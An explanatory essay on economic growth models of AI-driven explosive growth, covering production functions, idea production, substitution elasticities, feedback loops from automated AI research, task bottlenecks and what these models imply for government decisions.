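# How far growth models of AI-driven explosive growth can guide policy

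## What growth models say, and when a model matters for a decision

Economic growth models are small systems of equations that describe how an economy's output changes over time. Economists built most of them to explain why output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century. More recently, some economists have added artificial intelligence to these equations, usually by letting machines do work that earlier versions reserved for people, and their results differ widely. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) found that a wide range of growth models predict growth above 30 percent a year if AI lets capital substitute very effectively for labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use equations from the same family and also find that automation speeds growth up, but they describe the acceleration as "remarkably slow".

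Governments would like to know whether AI will cause explosive growth, because they borrow, tax and regulate based on assumptions about future growth. Whether they need to know before they act depends on the decision.

### Production, capital and the residual

A production function is a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common textbook version has two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L, and takes what economists call the Cobb-Douglas form:

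Y = K^α L^(1−α)

Here α is roughly one third. In a competitive economy, α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The other two thirds, the labour share, goes to workers.

Output doubles if both inputs double, but rises by only 26 percent if capital alone doubles, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. A third unit of capital adds another 18 percent of the original output, and a fourth adds about 15 percent. Returns diminish because, as Davidson explains, adding machines without adding people eventually leaves all the workers with their hands full.

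Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked out what this does to growth. In Solow's model people save a fixed fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while the labour force grows at a rate n. Write k for capital per worker and f(k) for output per worker. Then

dk/dt = s f(k) − n k

The first term is the new capital that saving provides, and the second is the capital needed to equip new workers. As k rises, the first term grows more and more slowly while the second grows in proportion to k, so the two eventually become equal. Capital per worker then stops rising, and output grows exactly as fast as the labour force. With α at one third, a country that doubles its saving rate ends up with 41 percent higher output per worker but the same growth rate as before.

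Solow pointed out an exception to this outcome. If an economy is productive enough and saves enough, s f(k) always stays above n k, and capital accumulation alone raises income per worker without limit. This case deserves more attention now than it did in 1956, because a shortage of workers does not limit the use of machines that can do a worker's job.

In the ordinary case, though, capital cannot explain lasting growth in output per worker, and there has been plenty of it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, noted that an hour of American work produced ten times as much value as a century earlier, which comes to 2.3 percent a year. So the production function needs another term:

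Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

A is total factor productivity, the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. Nobody observes it directly. If output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, the inputs account for ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 1, or about 1.7 percent, and the remaining 1.3 percent is growth in A. That remainder includes better technology, better management and any errors in measuring capital and labour. Solow treated technology as coming from outside the economy.

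### Where ideas come from

Romer brought A inside the model. The key step was to notice that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. In an example from 1990, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but no second design. If it also spent twice as long on the design and came up with a 30-megabyte drive, it would double all its inputs and triple its output, measured in megabytes. Ideas and physical inputs together therefore give increasing returns, which makes accelerating growth possible.

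Research then needs an equation of its own, the idea production function. One notation covers both Romer's version and the one that largely replaced it:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is now the stock of ideas, and E is research effort, whether by people or by machines. The exponent λ captures how much extra effort yields. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas; below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β captures how fast ideas get harder to find. Divide both sides by A and the growth rate of ideas, g, comes out as

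g = E^λ / A^β

A positive β means that, with the same number of researchers, the stock of ideas grows at a slower rate as it gets larger. The number of new ideas each year can still rise. For example, if β is 0.5 and the stock quadruples, the same researchers produce twice as many new ideas a year, but the growth rate halves because the stock is four times the size. Past discoveries reduce the number of new ideas they produce each year only if β is above 1.

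Romer's equation is the case β = 0 and λ = 1. The growth rate is then proportional to research effort, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same growth rate for ever. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

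But if growth is proportional to research effort, more researchers should mean faster growth. Jones (1995), testing growth models against twentieth-century data, pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while growth rates had stayed flat. A second article, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the repair, which amounts to making β positive. Growth now holds steady only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, and that happens when

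g = (λ/β) × the growth rate of research effort

If people do the research, research effort cannot outgrow the population forever, so long-run growth depends on population growth. Models of this kind are called semi-endogenous. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. Once machines do all the research, progress speeds itself up if this ratio is above 1.

The choice between Romer's and Jones's equations matters more over longer horizons. Suppose growth is 2 percent a year and AI doubles research effort once, relative to the path it would otherwise have followed. With Romer's equation, growth jumps to 4 percent and stays there. With Jones's, it also jumps to 4 percent but then declines. If we take λ = 1 and β = 2 for illustration, growth falls to 3 percent after ten years and eventually returns to 2, leaving technology permanently 41 percent above its old path. After ten years, technology is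 22 percent above its old path with Romer's equation and 15 percent above it with Jones's. After fifty years, the figures are 172 percent and 37 percent. The choice of equation therefore matters for a pension fund, though a finance ministry with a ten-year budget could perhaps ignore it.

Some economists disliked Jones's repair because it leaves research subsidies with no effect on the long-run growth rate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviews the alternatives that Alwyn Young and others proposed. In these models, a larger population also makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, the growth rate increases with population again; if it rises faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth.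 This seems a fair point in favour of the semi-endogenous version, which works with any positive β. But the objection shows only that the alternatives are fragile, and Jones conceded that only estimates of the parameters could show which class of models fits best.

### How easily one input replaces another

Solow opened the 1956 article by observing that every theory makes assumptions that are not quite true, and that this usually does no harm. But he warned that if a "crucial" assumption, one "on which the conclusions do depend sensitively", is dubious, then so are the conclusions. For AI and growth, β and the elasticity of substitution, σ, are two crucial assumptions.

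A taxi firm needs cars and drivers. If drivers' wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of cars, the firm would like to use more cars and fewer drivers, but an ordinary car earns nothing without a driver, so the firm might raise the number of cars per driver by only 2 percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in cars per driver divided by the percentage change in relative wages. Here it is 0.2, and drivers' share of the firm's costs rises. If the firm could also use driverless cars, the same rise in wages might lead it to raise the number of cars per driver by 30 percent. Then σ would be 3, and the drivers' share would fall. Two inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, which is the Cobb-Douglas case, the shares do not change.

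For a whole economy the usual formula is

Y = [⅓ K^ρ + ⅔ L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In this equation, σ alone can make the difference between a modest boom and a transformed world. An economy might start with one unit each of capital and labour, then increase its capital a thousandfold while labour stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, output rises by 50 percent, and more capital would not raise it further. If σ is 1, output rises tenfold. If σ is 2, it rises about 126-fold.

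*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) takes the evidence to show that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is not above 1 today. Its central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Even a very precise estimate of today's σ does little to answer that. An accurate estimate of σ for taxis made before driverless cars existed would have led to a wrong forecast of how easily capital could replace drivers.

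The same parameter also applies between tasks. If tasks are complements, the ones that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls these tasks weak links.

### Three things that go by the name of explosive growth

Explosive growth, in the strict sense, means growth of about 30 percent a year or more. Davidson applies this threshold to gross world product, the combined output of all countries. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a stricter definition, which requires output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If a disaster halved world output and it then doubled in a year, growth that year would be 100 percent, but output would only have returned to its earlier level.

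Other economists, including Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use "explosive growth" to mean super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Growth can meet one definition without meeting the other. A steady 35 percent a year is explosive in the strict sense but not super-exponential, while growth that rises gradually from 2 to 3 percent a year over a century is super-exponential even though it stays slow.

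The most extreme version is a singularity, where output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Not all super-exponential growth does this, and Trammell and Korinek distinguish the two main types. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises by a constant percentage each year. If it starts at 2 percent and rises by 2 percent of itself each year, it takes about 135 years to reach 30 percent, and output never becomes infinite. In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink fast enough for output to become infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate starts at 2 percent and rises in proportion to output, output doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5 and again after another 6.25, and becomes infinite in year 50.

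No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so a model no longer holds by the time it reaches a singularity. Davidson cites a curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE that goes to infinity by 2047 when extended forward, and this should not be read as a forecast. But the impossibility of infinite output is not a reason to dismiss a model's predictions for the years before the singularity, though they may be wrong for other reasons. In the hyperbolic example, growth passes 30 percent in year 47, when output is only fifteen times its starting level.

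### Levels and rates

Growth rates are hard to picture, and differences that look small compound into large ones. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) suggests first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the annual rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. At 16.6 percent, people would be a hundred times as rich after thirty years.

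| Annual growth | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | 2,620 |
| 100% | 32,768 | about 1 billion |

People in the AI industry have named figures across most of this range. Moll and Imas cite figures of 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 percent a year. Their own baseline for the next ten to fifteen years is 4 to 5 percent a year.

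The timing of the acceleration also matters. If output is to rise tenfold in fifteen years but grows only 2 percent a year for the first five, it has to grow almost 25 percent a year for the remaining ten.

This arithmetic is a good check on whether someone means what they are saying, but a weaker argument that they are wrong. A tenfold rise in output per hour would presumably have sounded wild to an American in 1890, and it happened, although it took a century.

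### When a better forecast changes a decision

A growth model matters for a decision when a plausible change in its forecast would change the best choice. A forecast can be interesting, accurate and disputed and still fail this test.

Suppose a government is considering a payment system that could send money to every household within days. It costs 100 million. If growth stays slow, the system saves 150 million over its life by making relief in ordinary recessions cheaper to deliver. If AI brings very fast growth and throws many people out of work at once, it saves 400 million. The government gains a net 50 million in the first case and 300 million in the second, so it should build the system in either case. Even a perfect forecast of AI-driven growth would not change this decision.

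If the system instead saved only 60 million in the slow case, the government would lose 40 million on it. A government that cares only about the average result should then build when the probability of the fast case is above 40/340, or about 12 percent. A study that moves its estimate from 5 percent to 20 percent is now worth paying for, because it changes the decision. A study that moves the estimate from 20 percent to 60 percent would be much bigger news, but the government would build either way. The value of information is how much one can expect it to improve the choice, however surprising it is.

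Davidson's work informed a decision by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted a working timeline for transformative AI to help it set priorities between causes, including the risks from AI. Strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100 would have ruled out AI that transforms the economy this century, but Davidson found none. For Open Philanthropy's purpose, it hardly mattered whether the probability of explosive growth was 20 percent or 50 percent, as long as it was not close to zero.

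Governments face harder cases. How much public debt a country can safely carry depends on how its growth rate compares with the interest rate it pays, and faster growth may well raise that interest rate too. Central banks and finance ministries also have to judge where interest rates are heading. For taxes and income support, the growth rate may matter less than the labour share, because most households live mainly on wages and most governments tax wages heavily. If wages stopped keeping up with growth, the problem could be much the same whether the economy grew at 3 percent or 30. In deciding how fast to let AI development proceed, governments have to weigh extra growth against some chance of catastrophe, and even a large and certain gain in income might not justify a small increase in that risk.

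## Feedback from automated research

In Jones's equation, population growth limits long-run growth as long as people do the research. AI might remove this limit, because a better AI system can do more research, including on how to build an even better system. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on λ and β, the two parameters of the idea production function.

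### When one technology improves itself

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the simplest version. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. Let A stand for the efficiency of that software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the amount of computing power, research effort E equals C × A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

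dA/dt = C^λ A^(1−β+λ)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, growth accelerates if the returns to research, λ/β, are greater than 1 and slows down if they are less than 1. Each doubling of A doubles research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But each doubling also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years and the third 0.76, and the infinite series of doublings is over after about 7.7 years. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Software then keeps improving without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

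A λ of 1.2 simplifies the arithmetic but is high, because λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. Setting λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 keeps the same ratio, but each doubling then takes 93% as long as the one before. The model reaches infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling, instead of 7.7 times. Progress accelerates when the ratio of λ to β is above 1, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them.

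Neither number measures how fast automated research is when it starts. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research organisation where Davidson works, separates the jump in speed when AI takes over research from any acceleration afterwards. Research could become ten times as fast on the day AI takes over and then slow down. The note also treats any acceleration as the lower part of an S-curve, since returns to research should eventually fall below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits.

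A measures efficiency. Ord points out that the amount of AI labour therefore explodes in this model, but that even an unlimited supply of it might fail at some kinds of work, for example where nobody has a clear way to check whether a result is good.

### When output pays for the research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) describes a feedback loop that does not need self-improving software. In one example, machines do all the research, but they are ordinary capital that people buy out of income. Ideas raise output, output pays for more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. With λ = 1, this economy reaches a singularity if β is below 1, the same threshold as in the software case.

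The machines do not have to do everything, either. Let machines do a share α of the tasks in production and a share κ of the tasks in research, and suppose that tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas way, so that more of one can always make up for less of another. The economy reaches a singularity if the following quantity is above 1:

loop gain = 1/(1−α) × κ/β

The name comes from *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026), a note that replaces a faulty proof of this result with one written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The condition itself was correct. A 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas eventually raises capital by 1/(1−α) percent, and a 1 percent rise in capital eventually raises the stock of ideas by κ/β percent. If the product of these two numbers is above 1, each round of feedback produces a larger percentage increase than the last.

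With α at one third and β at 1, automated research takes off only if machines do more than two thirds of research tasks. If α rises to one half, that threshold falls to half. Automating production raises α, so it makes takeoff easier.

### Several loops at once

Davidson and colleagues combine the technological and economic loops in one model. The model has several research sectors, such as AI algorithms and computing hardware, and progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Economists call this structure an innovation network.

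In a simplified version of the model, the amount of AI labour depends on how much the economy spends on chips, how much computing power each dollar buys, and how much work the software does with that power. The combined effect of the loops is the additional AI labour that a 1 percent rise in AI labour eventually produces.

In software research, AI does a share f_S of the tasks that people used to do, so research effort rises by f_S percent. If r_S is the returns to software research, software improves by r_S × f_S percent. Hardware research works the same way and adds r_H × f_H. These two terms make up the technological loop.

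The economic loop runs through output. AI labour also produces ordinary goods and services, and it does research that raises total factor productivity. Both raise output, and some of the extra output buys more chips. Once ordinary capital has caught up, the direct effect on production is f_Y percent, while the effect through general research is r_A × f_A divided by the labour share. The total is

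G = r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A / (labour share) + f_Y

If G is 0.5, an extra 1 percent of AI labour leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If G is 0.9, the total is 10 percent. If G is above 1, each round is larger than the one before and growth accelerates. When research fields also feed directly into each other, a matrix of links replaces the sum, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This again means that an initial increase comes back larger after passing through the whole network.

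Feedback loops that would each die out alone can therefore accelerate together. If r_S is 0.9, for example, even fully automated software research would slow down on its own. But if r_H is 4 and AI also does 5 percent of hardware research tasks, G rises by 0.2 to 1.1. Forethought adds up returns in a similar way across software, chip design and chip production. It roughly guesses that once AI takes over the work, software alone has a 50 percent chance of accelerating and all three together have a 90 percent chance, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

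In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 article for a general audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use published estimates of the returns to research to calculate how much automation explosive growth would take. They find that if AI takes over the same share of workers' tasks in every sector, only 13 percent is enough for explosive growth, meaning growth that keeps accelerating, and 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Going from 8 to 13 percent makes such a large difference because the multiplier 1/(1 − G) rises steeply as G gets close to 1. Automating hardware research has several times the effect of automating final production, because the historical returns to hardware research are unusually high.

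It would be an easy mistake to read 13 percent as a small step from where the economy is now.

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, handing 13 percent of workers' tasks to AI would cut the labour share from 67 percent of income to about 58 percent, a large change by historical standards. Aghion and colleagues also point out that this kind of model fits the twentieth century poorly. It predicts that growth and capital's share of income both rise as automation proceeds, but both stayed fairly stable while machines took over tasks throughout the century. Perhaps people invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones. In that case, the 13 percent would have to be net of new tasks, so AI would have to take over tasks faster than new ones appear.

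### A singularity within six years

The result that has attracted the most attention is a simulation by Davidson and colleagues in which a simple version of the model reaches a singularity within six years. They calibrate the model to trends in AI progress, then assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors.

Several assumptions produce such an early date. Software research is fully automated from the start, so the simulation skips the period in which AI does most of the work but progress still depends on people. Tasks are combined using a Cobb-Douglas function, so the 95 percent of tasks that people still do elsewhere never cap output. The simulation also starts from very steep recent trends in AI. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing power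 needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. A feedback loop that starts at that speed does not need to accelerate much to produce an early date. But part of the growth in computing power came from companies investing much more in chips, and investment cannot grow faster than output forever.

The equations also assume that every improvement feeds back instantly, an assumption that Ord argues matters a great deal. AI developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and their finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Growth can still be super-exponential for a while. If each round doubles efficiency and the generation time falls from a year to three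 months and then stays there, efficiency goes from doubling every year to growing sixteenfold every year, and then growth stops accelerating.

This is a good objection to the singularity, but a much weaker one to the idea that AI progress could become very fast. Ord similarly points out that if research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

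### Bottlenecks inside research

A more serious objection concerns the Cobb-Douglas assumption. Suppose research needs equal amounts of two kinds of work, one done by AI and the other by people, and AI capacity increases a hundredfold. Under Cobb-Douglas, research output rises tenfold, and another hundredfold increase would raise it tenfold again. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 0.5, output rises by a factor of only 1.98, and no amount of AI could more than double it. In this second case, 1 percent more AI labour produces 0.5 percent more research at the start, but only 0.01 percent more after the hundredfold increase.

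Aghion and colleagues regard an elasticity below 1 as the natural case, because above 1 people would not be necessary for research and ordinary capital accumulation would already be enough for a singularity. With an elasticity below 1, growth does not explode if machines do only a fixed fraction of research tasks, however large, because the tasks left to people limit it.

If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the effort going into each one grows exponentially. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by about 10 percent a year. If λ is 1 and β is 2, ideas grow by 5 percent a year, even with a constant number of researchers. That would be much faster than in the last century, but the growth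 rate would stay constant. For growth to keep accelerating, the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year would have to keep rising, or machines would have to take over the last task.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones quantifies the bottlenecks by calculating how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if its machines improved. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, making machines infinitely productive at everything they already do would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25. If AI can do only half of those non-labour tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, the factor falls to 1.44.

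Machines help much more by taking over new tasks than by getting better at the ones they already do. The figures below assume that machines are infinitely productive at every task they do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible until AI has taken over about half of the tasks that people do now. Beyond that point, the required gain in machine productivity falls as AI takes over more tasks. Machines have to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60 percent of human tasks, but only 10 times as productive if it takes over 80 percent.

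The evidence for an elasticity near 0.5 is suggestive. Jones cites earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated the elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of roughly 0.5. But that work compared teams of different people, and machines may not combine with people the way people combine with each other. Jones also gives an example from economics, where a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate. This is fairly convincing evidence that speeding up one task is not enough, but weaker evidence about a technology that could take over most tasks at once.

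Jones expects that very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of it. The objection therefore has less force in software, the field that Davidson and colleagues assume AI will fully automate. It still applies, because AI researchers test their ideas on scarce chips, and how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power is disputed. Even if software takes off, Jones warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the whole economy.

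Davidson and colleagues accept much of this. They call bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI and say that their six-year calculation omits them. But they argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Adding AI labour to tasks it already does has less and less effect, but each newly automated task gives the surplus labour another use. They describe their overall result as "a statement about possibility".

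The reply is mathematically correct, and it fits the result of Aghion and colleagues, in which automating a constant percentage of the remaining tasks gives steady growth and automating them persistently faster makes growth accelerate. But the disagreement is now about the pace of automation, which the original condition did not include. Someone who thinks the last tasks will be the hardest to automate can accept the model's equations and still expect no explosive growth.

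However, a 225-fold ceiling on the speed-up would not reassure a government worried about AI systems improving faster than anyone can test them. Much smaller effects would also matter in the long run. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as today.

### Why the condition does not give a date

The condition is most useful to policymakers as a guide to what to measure. Davidson and colleagues name the labour share, the returns to research and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. The argument over bottlenecks is a reason to also measure how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Automation figures for each sector are more informative than a single average for the economy, since automating a few percent of hardware research can matter more than automating the same percentage of shop work.

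The condition is much less useful for predicting when anything will happen. In the earlier one-sector model with β = 1, if software efficiency starts out tripling every year, the first doubling takes about seven and a half months.

| λ | Time until efficiency is about 1,000 times higher | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.05 | 5.4 years | 19 years |
| 1.01 | 6.1 years | 91 years |
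| 0.8 | 12.7 years | never |

A change in λ from 1.05 to 1.01, far too small to measure reliably, delays the singularity by more than seventy years. Davidson and colleagues likewise note that in their model, output may take many decades to reach infinity when close to the threshold. The time until a thousandfold improvement is much less sensitive, differing by a factor of about three and a half across the whole table, including the case in which growth never accelerates. For most decisions, this time is more useful to estimate, because a regulator has to deal with systems a thousand times as efficient long before any singularity.

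Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equations, measuring the feedback loop over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on how returns behave at levels of technology that nobody has reached. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would show that progress was accelerating, but that pattern could continue forever without growth becoming infinite at any date. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Companies presumably know these figures already, so reporting them should take little effort. A government that saw a sharp fall would know it had less time to respond to each new system, whether or not a singularity was on the way.

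## Automated production and the tasks that hold output back

Growth could also explode without any help from research. Returns to capital diminish in Solow's model because machines need workers. If machines could do every task themselves, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, however many there already were. The production function would then shrink to

Y = B K

where B is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek count this among the main ways in which AI could raise growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes such machines as "digital workers", which an economy can buy more of whenever it spends more.

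### Growth from building machines

If an economy invests a share i of its output and loses a share δ of its capital to wear each year, it grows at the rate

g = i B − δ

and needs no new ideas to keep going. How fast this is depends on what the machines cost.

Suppose a worker with $250,000 of buildings and equipment produces $100,000 a year, and a robot costing $50,000 can do everything the worker does. With one robot in place of each worker, $300,000 of capital produces $100,000 a year, so B, the yearly output per dollar of capital, is one third. If the economy invests 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year, it grows by 1.7 percent a year, which is no faster than rich countries grow today.

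But robots are now cheap compared with the buildings they work in, so firms would want more of them. If robots and equipment combine in Cobb-Douglas form, firms replace each worker with ten robots, B rises to 0.62 and growth rises to 7.4 percent. If the economy also invests half its output instead of a fifth, growth is 26 percent. If the price of robots also halves, growth reaches 44 percent.

Full automation makes explosive growth possible, but only if machines are cheap and investment is high. If machines keep getting cheaper, B keeps rising and growth accelerates. The economist William Nordhaus calls this acceleration a supply-side singularity, although growth is only double-exponential if machine prices fall by a steady percentage.

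Measured GDP growth could still be slow even when no task needs a human. Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending, and people may keep moving their spending to newly invented goods. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that theory alone cannot determine whether the combination would raise or lower GDP growth.

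### Weak links

Most of the disagreement is about the period before full automation, when machines can do only some tasks. The economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow sectors expand. Aghion and colleagues apply this to automation and conclude that tasks that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect and call such tasks weak links.

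When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output behaves like average speed on a journey with many equal legs. If half of the legs take no time, average speed doubles, and it can't rise further unless the other legs get faster. In symbols, 1/Y is the average of 1/Y_i over all tasks, where Y is output and Y_i is the amount of task i done.

If every Y_i starts at 1 and machines then do unlimited amounts of a share s of the tasks at no cost, the terms for those tasks drop out of the average. This lowers 1/Y to 1 − s and multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). The calculation assumes that the people who used to do those tasks produce nothing afterwards. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, and output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s)².

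The table also shows results for an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) use in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Each entry is the factor by which output rises.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, labour stays put | σ = 0.5, labour moves | σ = 0.3, labour stays put | σ = 0.3, labour moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
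| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would make the country between 1 and 4 percent richer. A gain this small is consistent with growth since the early 1970s, which stayed at about 2 percent a year even though a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of that time.

The bottom row gives sceptics less support. If 90 percent of tasks became free over fifteen years and people moved to the rest, output would rise a hundredfold, which is growth of 36 percent a year. That is explosive in the strict sense, although it would stop after fifteen years. Weak links limit output, but the limit can be very high. Moving displaced workers to other useful work doubles the limit when half of tasks are free and raises it tenfold when 90 percent are, so helping people change jobs becomes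 more valuable as automation spreads.

Jones and Tonetti also consider what happens if cognitive labour becomes free, assuming it is half of all labour and so a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3 and no displaced workers change jobs, GDP rises by less than a fifth. If all the displaced office workers moved into the remaining manual work and did it as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar example from the published version of Jones's essay, in which cognitive labour is half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent.

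Jones and Tonetti base their case for such a low σ partly on studies of substitution between capital and labour. A review of many such studies put the average elasticity at 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures include the effect of firms handing whole tasks to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

Computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, its share should have risen. This is good evidence about computers as firms have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI, because a technology that takes over new tasks can gain income from each of them even while its price falls.

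### What automation did for past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to ask how much of American productivity growth since 1950 came from automation. In their model, a firm can use either workers or machines for any task and picks whichever is cheaper. It switches at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Total factor productivity therefore grows at the rate

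baseline + (capital's share of income) × (gap)

The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's improvement and everything else, such as better-quality products.

To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines took over tasks. When people crowd into fewer tasks, each task gets more labour, which appears in the statistics as rising labour productivity. After an adjustment for labour's share of income, that productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, crowding accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent. With that baseline, machines must account for all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in total factor productivity. Since capital's share of income averaged 35 percent,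 machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

A baseline near zero is more plausible than it sounds, because the official statistics already remove the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

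They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving, but only at the tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income, which was actually 42 percent in 2023, falls almost to zero, and further improvements hardly matter. Productivity growth falls by 1.0 percentage point a year, which is 87 percent of the total. The 87 percent is a lower bound if, as they assume, firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. It drops to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, meaning productivity would have fallen.

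The 1.7 percent figure is based on estimates from Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. Jones and Tonetti told it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

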